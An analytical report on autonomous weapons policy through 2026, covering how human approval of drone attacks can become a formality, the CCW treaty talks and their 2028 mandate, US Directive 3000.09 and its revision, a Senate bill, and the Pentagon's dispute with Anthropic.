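The letter has held up best, although it is hard to say when its prediction came true. It took about five years if the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya, or eleven if Zaporizhzhia was the first real case. But the letter predicted only that deployment would be feasible, which comes before any confirmed attack. The estimate of 20 to 30 years was too long if it referred to any drone that can find and hit a class of object. It may yet prove right, or even too short, for a machine that can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian in a crowded town. The robotics researchers' estimate of 18 months can't really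 be checked, because it was for how long a weapon would take to build, not when an army would admit to having one.

Boulanin made a more cautious prediction, telling Defence Procurement International that the practice of keeping a human in the loop was unlikely to change any time soon. That has held up fairly well for normal practice on land. His view and the open letter can both be right, since a weapon can be feasible for years before many armies use it.

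Newer forecasts are vague in the same way. In 2026 President Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year, while Azhnyuk told NPR it was "not unthinkable" that drones would choose their own targets some years from now. Unless forecasters specify which targets, how reliably and how often, people can argue about whether a forecast came true long after its date has passed. A government that hears "20 to 30 years" may also not notice that the expert meant a harder task than the one armies will try first.

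### When approval becomes a formality

Even if public records showed whether a person had approved each attack, they could give a false picture, because an operator who approves every attack may have no time to judge any of them.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one operator receives approval requests from a group of drones. Each request shows a picture and a location. The operator needs 20 seconds to check what the object is, look for civilians nearby and decide whether to approve.

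| Requests per minute | Seconds available for each | Operators needed for 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | 20 |

One operator can cope with three requests a minute only if they arrive evenly, and they will not. If requests come at random and average two a minute, more than three will arrive in about one minute out of seven. A drone group that finds an enemy column will probably send many requests at once, after a long period with none.

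According to Hindustan Times, Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones in January 2026 and said a single soldier controlled it, a claim nobody has independently verified. Control may have meant directing the swarm's flight rather than approving its attacks. If the soldier had to rule on 200 attack requests in ten minutes, each would get three seconds. At 20 seconds per request, the same work would take seven operators ten minutes, or one operator more than an hour.

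The system's designers must then decide what happens to requests the operator does not reach. At six requests a minute, an operator who takes the full 20 seconds on each leaves three unanswered every minute, or 30 after ten minutes. If unanswered requests lapse, the operator keeps control but the army gives up half its attacks. If the drones attack when nobody replies, then regardless of how the manual describes the role, the operator is only on the loop.

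A commander who wants to carry out every attack and keep a person in the loop can let the operator approve requests in batches. At 30 requests a minute in batches of ten, the operator has only two seconds per target, although the 20 seconds for each batch looks acceptable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the result as pressing a "go" button with minimal insight into what the weapon is doing or why.

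To see the effect on civilians, suppose that 5 per cent of requests are mistakes and that the operator never refuses a correct request. Suppose also that the operator catches nine out of ten mistakes when given 20 seconds, but only one out of ten when given two seconds.

| | Three requests a minute | Thirty requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in an hour | 180 | 1,800 |
| Mistaken requests | 9 | 90 |
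| Mistaken requests refused | 8.1 | 9 |
| Mistaken attacks | 0.9 | 81 |
| Share of attacks a person approved | 100% | 100% |

Requests rise tenfold and mistaken attacks rise ninetyfold. The bottom row does not change, so an army could truthfully report that a person had approved every attack in both hours, although in the second hour the operator stopped only one mistake in ten.

The pressure to accept less human approval comes from the speed of the enemy's weapons. Azhnyuk told NPR that machines can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days, and that a country that refuses to use AI for decisions will lose to an enemy that uses it. A Popular Science article described a hypothetical defensive swarm that meets a thousand hostile drones above a crowd. If a person had one minute to approve all the shots, each drone would get 0.06 seconds, which is less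 time than a person needs to react to a light coming on. The choice would then be between letting the software fire and not firing at most of the targets.

Software that only proposes targets falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the degree of human control still depends on how long the approver has to decide and what they can see. +972 Magazine and The Guardian reported that Israeli systems called Lavender and The Gospel generate and rank targets for people to approve. The Israeli military disputes this description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

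Better measures would record the time spent on each approval, the information on the screen, what the system does when nobody answers, and the share of requests that operators refuse. In the example, that share falls from 4.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent as the operator becomes overloaded. It could also fall because the software has improved, so an army would have to check by inserting requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many its operators catch. Outsiders could judge the results only if the army shared its logs.

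## The treaty talks and their deadlines, 2013 to 2028

The CCW's parties have met most of the deadlines they set themselves on autonomous weapons since 2013, largely because each required only a meeting or a report. States missed the best-known deadline for a binding treaty, the end of 2026. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had set that deadline but had no power to enforce it.

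### From informal meetings to a three-year mandate

In November 2013, less than six months after governments discussed Heyns's moratorium, the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year. After three years of such meetings, the review conference of December 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The United Nations cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because several states had not paid their contributions, and the group first met that November.

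In 2019 the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which set no date for a binding rule. The review conference of December 2021 could have opened treaty negotiations. For the first time, most of the convention's parties (125 at the time) wanted curbs on the weapons, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. The United States and Russia were the most prominent opponents, and the conference ended with a vague statement about considering measures acceptable to everyone.

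In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element, such as a definition or a prohibition, could go into either a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments could draft together without first agreeing on whether they wanted a treaty. The parties asked the group to report by the end of 2026, and preferably before the end of 2025, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a page by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament.

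The group missed the earlier date. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) lists the statement among the highlights of that session. Reaching Critical Will reports that the parties' annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates of the 2026 sessions.

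Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called in October 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. Later accounts differ about what the deadline was for. The Associated Press describes it as a date for launching negotiations. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that Guterres had wanted states to conclude the treaty by the end of 2026, according to A News. Her version fits the original appeal. By August 2026 campaigners were asking only for negotiations to begin that year, so even the deadline's strongest supporters had stopped expecting a finished treaty.

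### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few objectors cannot block a resolution. But its resolutions do not bind states, and its vote for negotiations does not start them in the CCW.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the next one a year later, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which incorrectly calls it the first. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules, five opposed it and nine abstained. The opponents were the same three countries, the United States and Israel, while China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

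The American vote matters more than the increase from three opponents to five, because the United States is one of the leading producers whose consent a CCW treaty needs. The 163 votes were cast in the First Committee, where all Assembly members discuss disarmament. The full Assembly votes separately on the committee's texts, usually in December. Press coverage of the November talks gives only the committee's count, although some of it says the Assembly had already adopted the resolution.

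### What the September elements require

The group's draft was fairly weak even before the final session. In January 2026 some observers complained that it recommended legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). One paragraph would also have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations to stop raising new ideas and help him finish.

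The last session opened on 31 August. On its final day, 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was in doubt. In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7.30 that evening, according to the United Nations transcript. Stopping the clock lets diplomats keep working after a session is due to end without formally missing the deadline. The group adopted its report, dated 4 September, by consensus.

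American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text that day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post. Officials switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number in many other delegations.

In the elements they adopted, states accept that using an autonomous weapon lawfully in war requires control and human judgement. The following week, In den Bosch told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the text also specifies how people exercise that control. The measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Under the elements, people remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The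 ICRC called the inclusion of this point significant, but the group had already agreed on it in its 2019 principles.

The elements state that control is necessary but do not specify how much is enough. Italy's delegate said the text recognises control exercised "directly or indirectly". This wording leaves open how far careful testing before fielding can replace an operator's power to stop an attack, the question the ICRC raised in 2016. Norway said states had yet to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie".

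Suppose an army wants to use a drone to find and attack military lorries in a town. Under the elements, people must exercise control and judgement over its use and understand its likely effects. A deleted provision would have required a person to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Without that provision, the army could argue that its officers exercised enough control by testing the drone and choosing the area and type of target, even if nobody looked at a lorry before the drone hit it.

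The delegations also removed the requirement for ethical considerations and the references to explainability and traceability, properties that would help investigators work out how a system reached a decision and who was responsible. France listed several subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Norway regretted that the final text did not require a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

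An earlier draft by the group prohibited unpredictable weapons, but the final text bans neither those nor weapons that target people. France and Spain still see a two-tier structure in the elements, while Cuba complained that it was missing. Both descriptions are defensible, since the elements contain prohibitions but, according to the ICRC, mostly restate general principles and rules of humanitarian law.

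Human Rights Watch pointed out that the final report also omits earlier references to design and development, according to IANS. This deletion matters most for timing, because a rule on use alone leaves armies free to build the weapons. In den Bosch said that the risk-reduction measures cover various stages of a weapon's life, so parts of the text still apply before fielding. But these measures are voluntary and don't yet require anyone to change a design.

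The group recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations despite its weaknesses. Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

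### One year or five

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding instrument. They wanted a treaty agreed within a year, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. The Associated Press names the same seven states but gives no timeframe. NPR reports that the ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year and that the United States proposed five years to discuss optional guidelines. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost from the German technology site heise, also says the United States proposed five years. The five-year figure is well supported, but the one-year figure for the seven states comes only from The Guardian.

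The gaps in the September elements could be used to argue for either timetable. The American delegation told the preparatory meeting that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It wanted a multiyear mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups for technical and legal questions. It also wanted states to exchange information about their practice, because that practice and the technology were changing fast. These are reasonable requests for a difficult text. But if the Washington Post's account is right, American and Russian diplomats created some of the gaps by deleting safeguards that other governments had supported.

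Norway argued that delegations could settle the remaining questions during negotiations, bringing in specialists where needed. It pointed to the CCW's earlier talks on explosive remnants of war (unexploded or abandoned munitions). The parties agreed in December 2002 to negotiate on these and adopted Protocol V in November 2003, so a year can be enough to negotiate a protocol in the CCW. But Protocol V deals mainly with clearing up after a war, which governments can accept more easily than limits on a weapon they want.

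The expert group met formally for only 30 days in the three years from 2024 to 2026. At ten days a year, five more years would allow 50 days of formal talks. Governments could fit 50 days into a single year, although small delegations would struggle to attend. Panama proposed fewer days, at most five, if the group was only going to repeat its old discussions.

Russia's case for waiting has changed. In 2017 it said discussion was pointless without working prototypes, according to *Rusko zákaz OSN nezajímá*, an article in the Czech magazine Reflex. It conceded that states had banned undeveloped weapons before, but called autonomous weapons a broader and more complex class that people did not yet fully understand. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Russia has since used a working autonomous weapon itself. The lack of prototypes was evidently not its only reason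 for opposing a rule, because in September 2026 it still saw no convincing arguments for any "preventive" restrictions and said the weapons could bring big advantages in complying with humanitarian law.

Israel also opposes binding rules. At the preparatory meeting it offered to continue the discussion but proposed no deadline, and it stressed that the elements did not commit states to any particular kind of agreement.

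China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept and likewise did not specify a period. According to RBC-Ukraine, The Guardian counted China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described China's position to The Straits Times as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia blocks a treaty, China can be open to one without having to accept any limits. The United States told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control in meetings that week, but it declined to support a binding treaty.

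Ukraine was also open to a protocol, but neither LB.ua nor RBC-Ukraine reports a Ukrainian argument about when the rules should start. Ukraine has military reasons both to oppose and to support such rules, since it depends on drones with growing autonomy and Russia uses similar weapons against its towns.

European governments disagreed about how hard to press for a date. Austria said rapid technical progress left "no more time to dwell" and warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Ireland thought that after ten years, further conceptual discussion was no longer appropriate. The United Kingdom stressed broad support and the need to preserve consensus, and did not ask for a deadline.

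Reports disagree about whether France and Germany support a binding treaty, partly because both governments would accept one but were also prepared to settle for less. France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work with others on a mandate everybody could accept. In November it sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Germany's foreign ministry told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and considered the deadline at the end of 2028 important, but did not rule out another kind of mandate.

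Singapore gave a different reason for patience. Its delegate said that many countries would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one would fall short if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. India wanted enough time for structured discussions because the technology was changing quickly, and it worried that rules could impede legitimate research.

Campaigners thought the years of preparation were a reason to move quickly. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argued that one year would be enough, given the progress already made. According to Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn wanted negotiations before the weapons became "entrenched in military practice". RBC-Ukraine reported that Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, rejected the American timetable because states can agree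 treaties in 15 months. The convention on cluster munitions took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008.

### The compromise of 21 November

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled the same day. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, so the parties could not adopt an agenda. No other state backed Russia's demand that observers speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK. The conference president, Julien Thöni, moved the talks behind closed doors.

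Further Russian objections forced him to cancel some formal meetings, and on the last night delegates argued for hours over a few words, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately drawn out the talks, while the Americans had sought a statement everyone could accept. The United States opposed a binding treaty but was apparently willing to let the process continue in some form.

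The parties reached agreement after four o'clock on Saturday morning. States have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", Thöni explained, so the parties chose a weaker verb. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Governments will then decide, again by consensus.

The new mandate goes somewhat further than the previous one, since the group must now produce a whole instrument. Nakamitsu said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The two-year period is closer to the one year campaigners wanted than to the five years the United States wanted. But if the group fails to agree by the end of 2028, nothing becomes binding, and a party that prefers that outcome can withhold its consent. The parties could also extend the mandate again.

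Reuters reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules within a short period. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told the agency the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute expected the weapons to proliferate in the meantime.

### When a 2028 agreement could take effect

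Even if states agree on a binding protocol in 2028, it will not apply immediately. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to be bound. The last two new protocols each took nearly three years from adoption to entry into force. Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, took from 13 October 1995 to 30 July 1998, and Protocol V took from 28 November 2003 to 12 November 2006.

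The next table adds these intervals to three possible dates for agreement, as an illustration rather than a forecast. It assumes that states adopt a binding protocol on 20 November of the year shown. The American plan, however, was for a non-binding instrument, which would not have needed to enter into force.

| Time allowed for the talks | Protocol adopted | In force at Protocol IV's pace | In force at Protocol V's pace |
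|---|---|---|---|
| One year, as the ICRC wanted | November 2027 | September 2030 | November 2030 |
| Two years, as states agreed | November 2028 | September 2031 | November 2031 |
| Five years, as the United States wanted | November 2031 | September 2034 | November 2034 |

Twenty willing governments could ratify much faster. If they all consented on the day of adoption in 2028, the protocol would enter into force in May 2029. They could also follow the rules voluntarily from the start. Delay is more likely to come from the group recommending a binding protocol in 2028 but leaving difficult paragraphs for later. One extra year of negotiations would move entry into force to the autumn of 2032.

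If the new protocol moved at the pace of the earlier ones, its first binding duties would come nearly five years after the November 2026 decision. Russia's Tyuvik drone reportedly went from its first public test to serial production in eleven months, so armies could develop and field several generations of weapons before the protocol took effect. The protocol would still take effect before weapons that take longer to develop are fielded, and manufacturers might adjust their designs earlier if they expected governments to ratify it. But a rule taking effect in 2031 is very unlikely to come before the fielding of a drone that needs only a software update.

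### Ways around the consensus rule

Article 8 of the convention offers one way to call a treaty conference without the agreement of every party. One or more states can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 of the 128, a negotiating conference follows, open to all states, including those outside the convention.

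By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. That is only one more than a majority requires. Delegations later weakened the draft those governments had supported, and some of the governments might hesitate to call a conference over American and Russian objections.

A majority might not be able to adopt the protocol either. Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A state that objected could therefore claim a veto over the final text. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a working paper on the options within the CCW, and Panama pointed out that it included this one.

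States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on mines and cluster munitions. The mine treaty took about 29 months from the start of its separate process to entry into force, and the cluster munitions convention took about 41. At the same pace, a process launched in February 2027 would produce a treaty in force between July 2029 and July 2030, one to two years before a CCW protocol agreed in 2028 would take effect. If supporters wait for the CCW to fail and start in February 2029, their treaty would enter into force between July 2031 and July 2032, about the same time as a successful CCW protocol.

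The General Assembly could provide another route, because a majority there can set up negotiations or adopt a finished text. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. A similar move on autonomous weapons seems possible, given the 163 votes in the First Committee. But some governments that voted for negotiations may still want to hold them in the CCW.

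South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but opposes moving the talks elsewhere, because a single forum brings together states with different security interests. South Korea fears that parallel efforts would leave countries with conflicting standards, and Russia also rejects other forums. Stop Killer Robots considers the choice of forum less important than starting negotiations.

The main disadvantage of an outside treaty is that the most important producers would probably not join. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, Türkiye does not want the talks to lead to them, and China has not committed itself. Members could set a standard for their own forces and stop supplying parts for prohibited weapons, but they could not require a rival outside the treaty to keep a person in control. A country facing such a rival might therefore stay out as well.

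Producers would be more likely to join a CCW protocol because they would help write it, but they could still decline. Russia, for example, could agree to the wording in 2028 and never consent to be bound by it.

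## National rules adopted while treaty talks continued

A government can restrict its own armed forces without a treaty. The United States did so in November 2012, a year before the CCW's parties agreed to hold even an informal meeting on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) covered the design, development, testing, fielding and use of such weapons, most of which did not yet exist. In January 2023 the department replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the same directive number. If national rules like these work, states could get some of the benefit of an early treaty without waiting for Russia's consent.

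The revision changed little. A Department of Defense news report quoted an official calling it "a clarification, not a major change", and the Arms Control Association found the new text remarkably similar to the old. In Renic's terms, the directive was ex ante for drones that look for their own targets and post facto for ship defences like Phalanx, which it mostly exempts.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

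The main requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A person does not have to be in the loop. The service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

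Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving this ambiguity in place. The directive does give the phrase some content by attaching duties to it. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Its controls must show the crew what it is doing and let them switch functions on and off. The armed forces must also train operators and test the weapon against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

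These duties resemble the limits on duration and area in the December 2025 Geneva draft, but the directive sets no maximum for either. A commander could intend a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for an hour or a whole province for a day, and officials would have to decide whether each was appropriate.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Suppose the US Army owns a drone that steers itself to a lorry its pilot has picked, and engineers want to add software that lets it search for lorries itself. The directive classes the existing drone as semi-autonomous. The updated drone would be autonomous, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target, but not tanks in general. The update would also count as a modification that needs approval from senior officials. The directive therefore covers software updates of this kind,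 which make it hard to say when an autonomous weapon was fielded.

The drone needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before "formal development" can begin. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits where and for how long the drone can attack, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

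In a smaller programme, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, at the end of a phase in which engineers mature the technology. By then they may already have a working prototype. A software update may have no such review, which makes it hard to say when the first approval is due.

The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research. The officials now need results from realistic tests, trained crews, a finished legal review, a way to monitor the drone in service, and evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. If they approve, the army may send the drone to find and attack lorries without anyone approving each attack.

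Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though they still go through the ordinary process for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

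The directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target equipment. A weapon that selects people would need both approvals unless an official waived them. The ICRC wants to ban these weapons, but the directive leaves officials free to approve them.

The first exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. A drone that can choose its own targets can avoid the senior review if the army intends to use it only with a pilot choosing them. The chair of the Geneva talks took the opposite view in September 2026, saying a system counts as autonomous if it has the capability. The directive partly compensates for relying on intent by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval.

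The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need." A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the department must do so within 30 days and give the reasons, the weapon involved and the expected duration. Other laws require it to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These laws require the department to inform Congress, but not to wait for its consent.

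The public learns much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how often officials have rejected an autonomous weapon, or whether they have ever considered one. This secrecy also hinders Anderson and Waxman's plan for standards to grow out of national practice.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

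### The pressure to revise it in 2026

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that need no further action by an operator. If American forces do have a person approve every attack, they could stop doing so without changing the directive. The official's claim cannot be true of every weapon, because the American delegation said in 2013 that Aegis and Patriot can operate autonomously under supervision.

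In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets. It has not published the doctrine, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop and anticipates future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

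In May, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the directive "absolutely needs updating". President Trump ordered an update on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The defence secretary had until 3 September, 90 days later, to issue the new version, and had to review it every year afterwards. It is unclear whether he met the deadline.

The president's order could lead to a stricter or a looser directive. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might include a slow senior review. It also directs them to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An official could keep both reviews, shorten them or drop one, and still plausibly claim to be following the order. The order does not require a person to approve each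 attack.

People outside the Pentagon want different revisions to its directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. That could extend the directive to systems like Project Maven, which it leaves out because they don't fire anything.

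Michael Horowitz, who was assigned in 2022 to update the directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told the same outlet that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months. If he is right, that is a good reason to have a rule that one department can amend quickly. But the department could also loosen such a rule just as a new weapon is ready.

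A rule can also weaken while its text stays the same. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey shows that the department had few people to help projects meet standards of the kind the directive relies on. It does not show that anyone broke the directive, since some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

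Meanwhile the Pentagon was pushing for faster legal reviews and fielding. A memo of 28 September called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of reviewers receiving the information they need (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Two days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command was still a concept in October, but the Army had already ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems by fiscal 2028, including combat vehicles and what it calls "autonomous fires" (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a further memo two months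 after the announcement.

### What the Senate bill would make binding

Congress could put the directive's main requirements into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer remove them on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

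In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) attribute the provision to Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot. The Arms Control Association says most of the language came from a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts came from one that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, but Kelly voted against the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

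The bill would turn the existing review process into law. It would also require that autonomous weapons:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The bill would require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

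O'Shaughnessy and Oyer seem to overstate the effect of Kelly's amendment when they write that it would effectively override the president's order by preventing the removal of people from decisions to kill. A law would prevail over a directive, so the Pentagon could not simply drop the reviews. But NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, and "ultimate human responsibility" is compatible with having nobody in the loop. A commander who sends fifty drones to hunt for lorries can be responsible for every attack without having approved any of them.

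The duty to allow supervision and intervention might restrict the armed forces more. Read strictly, it would rule out a drone that picks a target after flying beyond radio contact, because nobody could call off the attack. A looser reading would allow the drone if a timer ended its search after twenty minutes. The military most wants autonomy where the enemy is jamming the radio link, so the law's practical effect would depend largely on which reading prevailed.

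The bill's record-keeping duty goes further than anything the United States accepted in Geneva. The committee approved the bill, which would require records of how a weapon chose its targets, three months before American and Russian diplomats got references to traceability removed from the elements there in September. A government may reasonably want stricter rules at home than it will promise to other countries, but the bill suggests that at least some American lawmakers think keeping such records is feasible.

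The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to slow the weapons down. Another section of the bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The office responsible for checking whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the war with Iran and the level of spending. Eight days later the House of Representatives passed its own version by 219 to 206, which included a programme for reporting AI incidents. For the committee's text to become law, the Senate has to pass it, it has to survive negotiations with the House, and the president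 has to sign the result or Congress has to override his veto. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such safeguards, so the rules remained a proposal.

The delay shows a weakness of national legislation as a way to act early. Both parties on the committee had accepted the rules on autonomous weapons, but the rules were attached to a trillion-dollar bill that stalled over other matters. A law like this one doesn't need the consent of foreign rivals, as a treaty does, but it can still fail because domestic parties disagree about a war.

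### Anthropic and the question of who decides

A company that supplies the software can also set limits before a weapon is fielded. In 2026 the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Congressional Research Service describes the dispute as one over autonomous weapon systems. The dispute raised the questions of whether AI like Claude is reliable enough yet to use in these weapons and who should decide when it is.

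The government answered the second question in the president's June order. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the order's policies, although an agency can grant exceptions of up to a year. In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of the order, the Council on Foreign Relations says people largely consider this clause a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

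The order addresses the concern about reliability by defining it as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and by directing agencies to test for it. But the government judges the results. A supplier that thinks its model is not ready can say so, but it risks losing the contract if it tries to enforce that view by restricting how the armed forces use the model.

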